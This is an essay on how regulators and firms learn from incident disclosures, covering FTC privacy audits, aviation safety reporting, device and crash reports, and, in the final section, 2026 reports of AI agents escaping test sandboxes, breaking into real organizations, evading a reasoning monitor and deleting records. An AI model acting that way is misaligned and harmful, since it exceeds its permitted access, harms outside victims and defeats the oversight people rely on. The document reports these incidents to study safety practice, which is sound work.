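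Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan had reached a much more hopeful conclusion a few years earlier. They interviewed chief privacy officers with strong reputations, who said that the threat of FTC enforcement had given them influence inside their companies. Both studies may well be right about the people they covered. A privacy chief can have the board's attention while an engineer three levels down has never met anyone from the privacy team. Waldman's interviews seem more relevant to whether orders change practice, because engineers decide what data a product collects. Neither study measured whether users came to less harm.

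### What the assessors examined

The FTC's orders against Google and Facebook required an independent professional to assess each company's privacy program every two years, and FTC officials had told the press to expect rigorous audits. In *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (2018), Megan Gray, a lawyer who had worked at the FTC, examined the documents and found that the assessments were much weaker than that.

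Both companies had chosen a form of review called an attestation, in which management writes statements about its own privacy program and the assessor looks for evidence that they are true. Google had only seven statements, including that it had a written privacy program, had employees who worked on it, and adjusted it when the business changed. The assessor confirmed, for example, that Google had a public privacy policy and trained some employees. Gray quotes a security expert who compared a similar certificate to a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar and the judge confirms only that the athlete got over it.

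In Gray's password example, an assessor can check that a company has a policy requiring strong passwords, while an auditor would try to open an account with a weak one.

Many of the omissions she lists would matter to anyone hoping to learn from the assessments:

- Neither company's assessment appears to map where users' data goes, so an assessor could not tell whether it had gone astray.
- The public version of Google's first assessment covered a period in which the FTC found that Google had misled users of Apple's Safari browser, but it does not mention the case.
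- Google's assessor noted the company's wide variety of services, 30,000 employees and 70 offices in 40 countries, but then sorted all of its user data into three categories.

Gray worked from heavily redacted copies, so some of what she found missing may have been redacted. IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy* mentions that by the time her paper drew wide attention, she was working for DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes with Google. But the same article reports that PwC, which assessed both companies, appeared to concede that the company under review sets the standard used in its assessment. In 2017 the FTC also accused Upromise, a college savings service, of obtaining assessments that were too narrow, and insisted on approving the scope of future ones in advance.

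### Facebook before and after Cambridge Analytica

The 2012 order against Facebook followed charges that the company had repeatedly shared information it had told users they could keep private. The order banned further deception and required a privacy program with assessments for twenty years. According to IAPP's *Will public release of privacy audits be the wave of the future*, the first assessment covered written policies and samples of data, and found that the program met or exceeded the order's requirements.

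In 2014 the researcher Aleksandr Kogan collected data through a personality quiz app on Facebook. About 270,000 people installed the app, but Facebook's rules at the time also let it collect information about their friends, so the data covered as many as 87 million people. Kogan passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, against Facebook's terms. Facebook learned of this from a newspaper in December 2015 and asked for the data to be deleted, but did not tell the people affected.

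In 2017, PwC assessed Facebook's controls as effective. The assessment covered the two years to that February, according to Associated Press' *Audit clears Facebook despite Cambridge Analytica leaks* (2018), so Facebook discovered the leak during the period PwC reviewed. Of the report's 54 pages, 30 described how PwC had tested Facebook's practices, according to CPO Magazine.

The most likely explanation is that the tests checked the wrong thing. Kogan got the data through a channel that Facebook had built for developers, and the forbidden transfer took place outside Facebook's systems. If one of Facebook's controls required developers to accept its terms, the control would pass once an assessor verified that they had. A map of the data would have shown that information about millions of people was going where Facebook could not track it. The redactions make it impossible to say whether Facebook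 told PwC what it had learned in 2015.

PwC did notice a similar weakness at least once. The New York Times reported in November 2018 that PwC's 2013 assessment had found only "limited evidence" that Facebook checked how phone makers used the data it shared with them. The FTC received that finding, but it was blacked out in the public version of the report. If it had been public, other companies that shared data with partners could have learned from it five years earlier.

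In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay 5 billion dollars and accept a new order, which addressed many of the faults that Gray had described:

- The assessor must gather its own facts and do its own sampling and testing, and may not rely primarily on what management says. The FTC can remove it.
- Facebook must review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch and write down its decisions.
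- It must report to the FTC within 30 days when an incident exposes the data of 500 or more users.
- A committee of independent directors oversees the program, and Mark Zuckerberg must personally certify compliance, with penalties for a false statement.

Chopra voted against the settlement because it left the company's financial incentives alone. Without a change in those, he expected the violations to continue.

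The results so far partly support both sides. The new assessor found the "gaps and weaknesses" that the FTC later disclosed, whereas the old one had reported a program in good order. Since the program had almost certainly not got worse, the tougher rules probably made the assessment more honest. But a better assessment evidently does not prevent every failure, even of a kind the company has already paid billions for. In 2020 Facebook itself disclosed that some developers had kept receiving data about users who had stopped using their apps. Partly because of this, the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of violating the new order as well in 2023. Meta disputed the accusation.

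### Twitter's order and a possible case of learning

In 2009 intruders twice took control of Twitter's systems and sent false messages from users' accounts, including Barack Obama's. The FTC responded in 2011 by ordering Twitter to run a security program, have it assessed every two years for ten years, and stop misleading users about privacy and security.

In May 2022 Twitter agreed to pay $150 million for breaking the last of these promises. Between 2013 and 2019 it had asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, then let advertisers use them to target ads. More than 140 million people had provided this information. An assessor checking whether Twitter kept intruders out could have passed the company throughout, because nobody had stolen the data. The violations at both companies involved deliberate use or sharing of data, and the assessments were better suited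 to checking safeguards.

The timing of the case is somewhat more encouraging. In July 2019, the FTC charged Facebook with, among other things, using phone numbers collected for security to target ads. Twitter stopped doing the same thing that September and disclosed it in October, saying the use had been inadvertent. Someone at Twitter may have read the Facebook complaint and checked the company's own systems, which would be a clear example of vicarious learning. It could also be a coincidence, and researchers had exposed Facebook's practice a year before the FTC did. Twitter's internal messages from that summer would settle the question, but they are not public.

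Twitter's security did not clearly improve under the order either. In July 2020 a group led by a teenager tricked employees into giving up their login details and took over prominent accounts, much as the intruders had done in 2009. Two years later Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, told Congress that the company had never complied with the order. Twitter said his allegations were inaccurate.

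### What paperwork can be good for

The Facebook and Twitter cases may give too bleak a picture of these orders, because a company that fixed its security under an order and had no further trouble would not make headlines. By 2014 the FTC had brought more than 170 privacy complaints, and it has since penalized only a handful of companies for violating the resulting orders.

However, the FTC relies on companies and assessors to report violations, and Gray points out that a company has little reason to report data misuse that nobody else is likely to discover. A small number of penalties could therefore mean that most companies comply or that most violations stay hidden.

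The paperwork an order requires can put people and records in place that become important later. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, he told staff to give an outside writer full access to the company's systems. According to a 2024 letter to Congress from Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, security employees feared that this would expose users' private data and violate the FTC's order, so they arranged for colleagues to look things up for the writer. The order gave them an objection that their new employer could not easily dismiss. Records from Rite Aid's assessments also became useful when the FTC quoted them in its 2023 complaint.

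Research on Edelman's original subject partly supports this reply. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly compared the diversity programs of 708 American workplaces with the later share of women and Black people in management. Diversity training had little effect. Programs worked better when they made a particular person or committee responsible for results. If privacy programs work similarly, a company that copies an order would benefit more from the part that appoints someone with authority than from the part about training.

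### Telling practice from theater

The most useful evidence would measure the harm an order was meant to prevent. For a face recognition system, this might be the share of alerts that are wrong. If the order requires a company to delete data, it might be the share of accounts whose data has actually been deleted. A company under an order could report such figures each year, but it would have a reason to make them look better than they are.

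Unannounced tests avoid that problem. The Everalbum order already lets the FTC's staff pose as customers or suppliers without warning. Suppose a company ignores 5 percent of deletion requests. If the FTC sent 60 requests from ordinary-looking accounts and could check the result of each, it would have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one failure (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). An assessor who reads the deletion policy might never catch any. Model deletion is harder to test, but an expert could compare how well a company's current model recognizes people in the deleted photos with how well it recognizes people it has never seen. A large difference would suggest the company had kept more than it admitted.

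Publishing the assessments would help other companies as well as the public. Gray suggests that it would also discourage assessors from relying on management's word, because their own reputations would suffer if they did. But assessors might respond by using safer, duller language, as American bank regulators seem to have done once their orders became public. Requiring every assessment to list the tests that failed would make this harder.

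Researchers could use the same methods to test whether other companies learn from an order. In February 2023 the FTC accused GoodRx, a service for finding cheaper medicines, of sending health information to advertisers through tracking code on its website and app. Archived copies of other health websites show which trackers they carried before and after that date. If many health sites dropped the trackers named in the complaint while similar sites in other industries kept theirs, that would be much better evidence of changed practice than a new privacy policy.

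It is too early to know much about the effects of orders specifically about AI. The FTC's August 2025 order against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, is among the clearest examples. Workado had advertised the tool as 98 percent accurate, but the FTC said independent testing put it at 53 percent on general writing. Workado's first compliance report was not due until August 2026, a year after the order. The order requires Workado to have evidence for its claims but does not require a better detector, so the company could comply fully by claiming less. Anyone with a subscription could check whether the product had improved by repeating the same kind of test, and could also run it on competitors' detectors.

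## Confidential and public systems for reporting incidents

The FTC could issue orders only after it discovered a failure, often years after the harm. An incident report can reach other companies much sooner, and it can describe near misses that would never become enforcement cases. But someone has to be willing to write the report, and a person who admits a mistake may be giving evidence to the agency that can punish them.

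A 1974 plane crash showed what can happen when a report stays inside one company. That autumn, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. The pilots reported the incident through United's new internal reporting program, and United warned its other crews. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's *ASRS* notes that United had no way to share its warning with other airlines.

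### How a report travels through the aviation system

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and licenses pilots, set up a national reporting program in 1975. NASA, the space agency, has run it since April 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The steps below come from the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*:

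1. A pilot, air traffic controller, flight attendant, mechanic or anyone else describes what happened, on paper or online. A strip on the form carries the reporter's name and contact details.
2. The report goes to NASA, which has no power to fine anyone or suspend a license. Two analysts read it within five working days.
3. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the NTSB, with the names still attached. The FAA receives both kinds.
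4. If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA removes the identifying details and alerts whoever can fix it.
5. An analyst may phone the reporter to find out more, including why the mistake happened.
6. NASA returns the strip to the reporter with a date stamp and keeps no copy. It deletes anything else that could identify the people involved, and destroys the original report. Reports that analysts have studied in detail go into a public database.

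The stamped strip is valuable to the reporter because it proves they filed a report. Reynard's *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* distinguishes two protections. "Use immunity" means the FAA cannot use the report, or anything derived from it, to punish someone. "Transactional immunity" covers cases in which the FAA learns of the same mistake in another way, for example from a controller. The FAA can still record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the person's license if they filed within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately, and have no other violation on record from the previous five years. Neither protection covers accidents or crimes, and transactional immunity also excludes cases that show a pilot to be unqualified or incompetent.

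NASA sends the lessons back to the industry through alerts, research studies, the database and a monthly newsletter, *Callback*, which prints extracts from reports. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes a pilot near Las Vegas whom a controller had cleared to 3,500 feet on a moonless night. After asking at least three times, the pilot learned that the minimum safe altitude there was 4,800 feet. NASA had already received a similar report, so it told the FAA, which changed the procedure. NASA cannot order anyone to act on its alerts. By the end of 2023, it had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, about one for every 278 reports.

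### The public investigations that run beside it

After an aircraft accident, the operator must notify the NTSB, as the FAA's *ENR 1.14 Air Traffic Incidents* explains. NTSB investigators then collect wreckage and recordings and conduct interviews, and the board publishes its findings on the probable cause. It names the airline but usually refers to the pilots only by their roles.

These investigations are much more thorough than a pilot's own account, which NASA does not verify. But Reynard, who directed the NASA system, points out that accidents are rare, that pilots often die in them, and that survivors may not admit an error that could cost a fortune in court. Investigators can therefore usually establish what happened more easily than why. After a near miss, the crew is alive and seldom faces a lawsuit, and more than 70 percent of the reports to NASA describe a human error.

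The two systems also work at different speeds. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, early signs suggested that NTSB investigations of near collisions quickly reduced risks, sometimes only locally, while large-scale data analysis could take years to produce wider improvements. The public investigation of the TWA crash revealed United's earlier near miss, so the confidential system exists partly because of a public one.

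### Does protection bring in more reports?

There is fairly good evidence that people report more incidents when they are promised they won't be punished, although most of it comes from simple before-and-after comparisons. From 1968 to 1971 the FAA collected reports of near collisions, at first promising not to punish the people who filed them. According to Eisenbraun, the FAA withdrew that promise after about a year, reports fell dramatically, and the agency abandoned the program.

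The FAA's 1975 program also offered to waive penalties, but the aviation community did not trust the FAA with the reports. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive them. When NASA took over, reports rose about tenfold, according to testimony that Eisenbraun cites. Since the waiver already existed, the increase was probably due more to the change of recipient than to immunity.

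The original waiver covered everyone involved in an incident, even if somebody else had reported it. In 1979 Langhorne Bond, who ran the FAA, tried to abolish it. He said it had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in two years, while the FAA completed 324, and that one airline was giving its pilots blank forms to file whenever they might have broken a rule. Aviation groups replied that the abuses were minor. The compromise protected only people who reported the incident themselves and had a clean record.

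Reporting increased after the regulator narrowed immunity. NASA was receiving about 5,500 reports a year before the change, and *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) puts the later figure at about 32,000. In 2023 it was 106,087. Air traffic also grew over the same period, online forms made filing easier, and airlines began forwarding reports from their own programs. Still, the figures suggest that a regulator can narrow immunity considerably without losing the reports.

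In 1997 a freedom of information law forced Denmark's aviation regulator to reveal the contents of incident reports. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to Christensen (2007), in *Learning from Incidents*. In 2001 parliament made the reports confidential and barred the authorities from using them to prosecute people. Over the next two years, reports about flight operations rose by more than 75 percent, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

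The rise is weaker evidence than the fall, because the 2001 law also made it illegal not to report. The rise may also have been only a partial recovery. Denmark did not give a baseline year for the 75 percent increase. If the baseline was the 1998 level, reports would have returned to only about 88 percent of their 1996 number.

Prosecution seems to discourage reporting, much as exposure does. Moxon reports that Dutch controllers filed half as many reports after prosecutors brought a case against three of them over a near miss at Schiphol airport in 1998, although the court imposed no punishment. Dekker and Laursen describe a more general pattern in which reports rise when systems become confidential and drop when courts threaten to expose the people who file them. None of these comparisons had a control group, but coincidence is an unlikely explanation because reporting changed in the expected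 direction in several countries.

### Do more reports make people safer?

It is much harder to show that the reporting system prevents accidents. A hazard that NASA finds and the FAA removes, like the procedure at Las Vegas, could well have killed someone. But nobody knows how many accidents the system has prevented, and flying became safer for many other reasons, including better aircraft and equipment.

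A change in the number of reports doesn't necessarily reflect a change in safety. After a safety campaign in late 2002, reported runway incursions by Danish private pilots, in which an aircraft enters a runway without permission, rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 in 2006. Christensen presents this as gradual improvement, but the early rise may only mean that the campaign prompted more pilots to report, and the later fall may partly reflect a loss of interest in reporting. In *Aviation Safety*, Moore (1987) cites the FAA's statement that American near-collision reports had no statistical correlation with actual collisions. In 1985, the reports were increasing while the number of collisions was the second lowest in 20 years.

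Hospitals copied the aviation model, with disappointing results. AHRQ PSNet, a patient safety site, found no studies clearly showing that reporting systems reduce errors or harm. The Health Care Blog (2009) called medicine's unquestioning adoption of incident reporting a mistake.

*The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial that could provide better evidence. The trial assigns 20 nursing units either to ordinary reporting or to the researchers' own system, in which nurses choose one kind of medication error, learn to describe its causes, and hear what the hospital will do about it.

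### Device reports that doctors could not see

American manufacturers of medical devices must report malfunctions and injuries to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA puts most of these reports in a public database called MAUDE, which doctors and researchers search for signs of safety problems. But from the late 1990s it let some manufacturers send periodic summaries of problems it considered well understood, and it kept these in a separate internal database.

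Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News exposed the arrangement in March 2019. She found that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the internal database since 2016, and that about 100 kinds of device had been eligible. Many device safety specialists and a former FDA commissioner had never heard of it.

One of the devices was the surgical stapler, which cuts and seals tissue during operations. If it misfires, the patient may bleed or develop an infection. For 2016, MAUDE contained 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the internal database held nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. A surgeon who searched MAUDE after a stapler jammed would have concluded that the problem was very rare.

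The FDA wrote to doctors about staplers the day after the article appeared. The agency counted more than 41,000 individual reports between 2011 and March 2018, including 366 deaths. Once it added the summaries and the rest of 2018, the total was about 110,000. Most of the added reports described malfunctions, since manufacturers always had to report deaths individually. In June 2019 the FDA ended the program and released data on about 5.7 million incidents going back to 1999. In 2021 it put internal staplers in a stricter regulatory category, which requires manufacturers to test how well they work and to give surgeons better warnings.

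Summaries saved the FDA and manufacturers a lot of repetitive paperwork, but there was little reason to keep them from doctors. NASA offers confidentiality to encourage people to volunteer information, whereas device manufacturers had a legal duty to report. The FDA could have published the summaries without the manufacturers' names, or at least published the totals, and surgeons would still have learned that staplers often fail.

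### Crash reports without the cause

Since June 2021, NHTSA, the road safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system was on at the time or in the 30 seconds before. The rule covers both robotaxis and driver assistance systems that a human must supervise. NHTSA publishes the reports with the company's name.

A typical entry includes the place, the road and weather conditions, the vehicle's speed, what it hit, how badly anyone was hurt, and a written narrative of the crash. A company can ask NHTSA to withhold three items as confidential business information: the narrative, the software version, and whether the vehicle was operating in conditions it was designed for. Tesla routinely did so, including for crashes of its robotaxis in Austin in 2025, while Waymo generally left its narratives readable.

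Suppose an entry records that an automated car hit a cyclist at 15 miles per hour at dusk. An engineer at another company would want to know whether the software missed the cyclist, noticed them but misjudged where they were going, or braked too late, because each problem needs a different repair. If the narrative and software version have been removed, the engineer cannot even tell whether several crashes involved the same fault.

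Published counts can also mislead. In its first release, in June 2022, NHTSA listed 392 crashes involving driver assistance systems, 273 of them in Teslas. But Tesla had many more such cars on the road than most manufacturers, and its cars automatically send the company crash data. Other manufacturers often learned of a crash only if a customer complained, so a company can look safer because it knows about fewer of its cars' crashes.

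NHTSA staff can read the full reports, so the redactions do not stop the agency from investigating. In April 2024 the agency published its findings on 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot had allegedly been in use. It described 211 frontal crashes in which an attentive driver would have had time to respond, and criticized Autopilot for not doing enough to keep drivers attentive. This analysis was far more useful to other carmakers than the redacted entries, but it came almost three years after the investigation began.

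### Cruise and the incomplete report

On the night of 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet.

Cruise met with regulators the next day. According to a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, staff planned to show a video of the crash instead of describing what happened. They did not mention the dragging, and a poor internet connection interrupted the video in some of the meetings. More than 100 Cruise employees already knew about the dragging. The company also left it out of its first two written reports to NHTSA.

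California's motor vehicle department said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to operate without drivers, both because it considered the cars unsafe and because it believed Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Three published penalties followed:

- California's utilities commission, which regulates ride-hailing and robotaxi services, settled with Cruise for $112,500.
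- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty and extra reporting duties in a consent order in September 2024.
- Federal prosecutors reached an agreement in November 2024 in which Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence an investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

The law firm blamed poor leadership and bad judgment, and found no evidence that employees had set out to deceive regulators. The agreement with prosecutors was harsher. Either way, the omission hid the fact that other robotaxi companies most needed. Cruise's software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, which its rules said to handle by pulling over. Competitors could not check for the same flaw until November, when Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and described the problem in the public recall notice.

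A company deciding whether to report honestly faces a choice much like the one in the deterrence condition. Honesty pays when

h < d × s

where h is what an honest report costs the company, d is the chance that an omission comes to light, and s is what the company loses if it does. In an invented example, h is 10, d is 20 percent and s is 40. Hiding the facts costs an expected 8, so the company hides them. A regulator could change this by protecting honest reporters, so that h falls to 5. But if it also protects incomplete reports and s falls to 20, hiding costs only 4 and becomes the better choice again. Protection therefore works only if a company loses it by leaving out something important.

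Cruise's three penalties came to about $2.1 million, which was small for a company that General Motors had spent billions on. Losing its permits and the public's trust hurt Cruise much more. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later. The damage from the omission cannot be separated from the damage from the crash, and no study seems to have tested whether the case made other companies' reports more candid.

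### What confidentiality needs to be useful

People who report incidents must trust the recipient not to misuse their reports. NASA earns this trust by being independent of the regulator. In Denmark, the regulator receives reports itself, but the law bars it from disclosing them or using them to prosecute. A legal guarantee may therefore be enough to secure reporters' trust without an independent agency.

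Independence also helps because a regulator may want to defend its own record. After the US government fired most of its air traffic controllers in 1981, the FAA cited falling numbers of near collisions as evidence that flying was still safe. According to Moore, a consumer group obtained the raw reports and found that many had never reached the FAA's database. The agency later raised its count for 1984 from 299 to 589. An outside body should therefore be able to check the totals, even when the system is confidential.

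Somebody must also work out what the reports mean. Seferian and colleagues cite research in which only 32 to 65 percent of hospital reports contained useful information about underlying causes. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* cites another study, in which only 3 percent of processed reports included written advice on preventing a recurrence. NASA's analysts are mostly experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, who can tell when an account leaves out something important and can phone the reporter to ask about it.

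The lessons then have to reach people who can use them, including those who reported the incidents. *The Rise of Patient Safety-II* suggests that hospital staff lose interest in reporting when they see nothing change. NASA sends each reporter the latest issue of *Callback*, and Reynard thought most people would stop reporting if they saw no results. United's warning in 1974 reached its own pilots but not TWA's, and lessons from airlines' internal programs can still stay within one airline. The FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* counts 767 such programs at 262 operators, most of which share their reports with NASA.

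Protection for reporting incidents must not be used to hide harm. Aviation avoids this by excluding accidents and crimes from protection, and by letting the FAA investigate with evidence from other sources. Under similar rules for AI, a report of a near miss in a test could be protected, but a report that a system had injured someone would not be.

Most of the evidence that protection works concerns individuals, and it may not apply as well to companies. A pilot who reports a mistake wants to keep a license, and often wants to help other pilots. A company that reports its own incident, as Cruise did, must also reassure investors and worry about competitors, and its lawyers will probably edit the account. The aviation evidence therefore supports letting engineers at frontier developers report confidentially to an outside body more strongly than it supports giving the developers immunity.

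## How AI labs responded to each other's incident disclosures in 2026

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published reports about their own models breaking into or misusing other organizations' computer systems. They published largely by choice, without any promise of the kind of protection that people who report to NASA receive. The reports are the closest thing so far to a test of whether frontier developers learn from each other's failures, because one company's disclosure prompted a search at another.

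### OpenAI's disclosure

Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets, made the first report on 16 July, announcing that an AI agent had broken into some of its systems. It had detected the attack but did not know whose model was behind it, according to a chronology by the software developer Simon Willison.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models were its own. It had been measuring how well they could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards turned off to see their full abilities. The models escaped from a test environment that OpenAI had tried to isolate from the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. OpenAI called these findings preliminary. A week later it added that the models had used four accounts on other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other tests.

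Some people outside OpenAI wanted much more detail. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026), published on 24 July, quoted Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who asked for details "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it". A competitor had already learned something important by then.

### Anthropic's first search

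Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found suspicious runs on the first day and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organizations.

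All three incidents happened in exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. In each exercise, Claude's task was to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In the incident that Anthropic considered most serious, Claude obtained passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, Claude published harmful software that 15 outside systems ran.

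Anthropic notified the organizations on 27 July and published its report on 30 July. The two organizations it had reached had noticed nothing, and it was still trying to contact the third.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's files for about three months, and finding it took a day or two. Anthropic apparently could have found the incidents earlier but had no particular reason to look. It says it started the review in response to OpenAI's disclosure, and the dates support this. Hugging Face's announcement a week earlier had not prompted a review, probably because nobody outside OpenAI knew that the attack had started in a developer's own test.

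Anthropic needed little technical detail from OpenAI to find its own incidents. OpenAI's models had escaped through an unknown software flaw, while Claude had used a connection that someone had left open. Anthropic searched for any case of a model getting online from a supposedly sealed test. If it had checked only for OpenAI's flaw, it would have missed all three incidents. A short, early notice can therefore be enough to start a useful search, even if engineers need a fuller account later to make repairs. An anonymous notice about "a frontier developer" might have worked just as well.

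Fear may have played a part too. A competitor's disclosure plausibly gives a second company two more reasons to report honestly. Reporting does it less harm because it is no longer the only company to disclose, and an omission is more likely to be discovered because potential victims start checking their records.

The second company to report can also compare itself with the first. Anthropic ended its July report with a list of ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's. It described its own as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the fault lay more in how people had set up the tests than in how the model behaved. It also expressed "cautious optimism" because its newest model had stopped once it recognized that its target was real. By the autumn, neither claim fully held.

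### New testing rules in August

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported an incident of its own. In nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity exercise, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had turned on internet access deliberately, as it usually did at the time. The institute no longer does so by default. Its report made it harder to blame Claude's behavior entirely on internet access left on by mistake. The dates do not show whether the companies' disclosures influenced the institute.

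OpenAI published its promised technical report on 26 August, along with a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company had missed early signs, and concluded that it should have responded sooner. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages with other agents through an unapproved channel, and agents reaching the internet without permission. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the managers handling it did not understand why those messages mattered. They blocked some of the routes the agents were using and let the tests resume, and the agents found new routes.

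OpenAI also gave other developers some causes to look for. Agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. The test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident. OpenAI had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not running it on these tests. The company estimated that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face's systems.

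Five days later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out what the company now asked of every outside organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Most of the practices match a failure that had recently come to light:

| Practice | Failure it addresses | Where that failure had occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Block internet access by default, and check this before every test | Models could reach real systems | Anthropic's tests, by mistake; the UK institute's, by design |
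| Have the model look for weaknesses in the test environment first, under close supervision | Models escaped through an unknown flaw | OpenAI's tests |
| Confirm that the task has a solution | Models that were stuck looked for other targets | Both companies' tests |
| State limits as instructions ("do not access the internet") and list permitted targets | Claude received a false statement that it had no access, and no limits on where to look | Anthropic's tests |
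| Monitor every run live, and stop it if the model exceeds the limits | Nobody intervened in time | Both companies' tests |

Four of the five practices address failures that had occurred in Anthropic's own tests, so they are weak evidence that Anthropic learned from OpenAI. The second practice, strengthening the test environment itself, is better evidence. Anthropic said OpenAI's disclosure had made clear that it should do this, and none of Anthropic's own July incidents involved a model breaking out of a test environment.

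Anthropic also used details of the OpenAI and UK incidents to build cybersecurity simulations. In these, a model that Anthropic had trained on tasks that let it cheat tried to break out of its simulated environment and attack others. The released models Anthropic tested in the same simulations did not misbehave to the same degree. Anthropic thanked OpenAI for publishing the details. The technical account mattered here because recreating an incident requires knowing roughly how it unfolded.

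Both companies also paused work. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models until its new practices were in place. For several weeks, it also suspended the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior. OpenAI had committed to a two-week pause in its own reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). These pauses delayed the companies' work, which makes them more convincing than a new policy document. Anthropic's decision to search its own records shows that it learned from a competitor, but it stopped the tests only after finding evidence there, so its pauses were mostly a response to its own failures. OpenAI likewise attributed its changes to the Hugging Face incident, and its August summary does not mention Anthropic's findings.

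### The incident that the first search missed

The July search had relied on AI agents to find relevant records quickly, and it missed a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August because it was assembling records for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models that had agreed to investigate. They included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target. The problem was therefore at least three months older than Anthropic had thought.

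Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident on 9 September. By then it had widened its search to about 481 million records, including many from tests and training unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again but no others as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation in the September report. In July it had said that Claude attacked real systems because it took them for part of the simulation. It now said that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written. To check, its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points midway through an incident and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the targets were real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm but generally attacked anyway, stopping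 only when the evidence was unmistakable.

Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that favored continuing with the task, and that they were too willing to cause harm to complete it. In July, Anthropic had been encouraged by its newest model's decision to stop, but that decision now looked unreliable because the model kept attacking most of the time when researchers reran it. Anthropic also disclosed that another model had deleted some of a victim's records, which the company had not mentioned in July.

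The correction matters because other developers could have acted on the first version. A company that read only the July report might have fixed its network settings and instructions without changing its training. Publishing early carries that risk, but it seems worth taking in this case, since waiting would have delayed Anthropic's warning by six weeks, and engineers did need to check their network settings. The risk would have been much greater if Anthropic had not corrected the report. Regulators seldom have a routine way to update an outcome after publishing it.

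The two companies' reports were also more informative together than either was alone. OpenAI's response relied heavily on monitoring models' written reasoning. Anthropic tried its own monitors of this kind on its incidents, and they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. A separate type of monitor, which blocks dangerous actions as they happen, caught it. OpenAI's monitors might have performed better, but a developer that read both reports would know not to depend on monitoring written reasoning alone. The airline research similarly suggested that airlines learn more from failures with varied causes.

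### False tips and visa applications

Anthropic made its next disclosure on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In tests and in use by Anthropic's staff, Claude had used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around limits on its access to data and web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considered these cases much less serious than the earlier break-ins and said they had caused minimal harm. It did not name the organizations, partly to avoid exposing their weaknesses and partly because they had asked it not to.

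Two of them became public almost immediately anyway. A State Department official told Axios that one of Anthropic's models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public form, one in May and 19 in August. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the department processed none of them and that the White House responded by demanding immediate disclosure from all AI companies.

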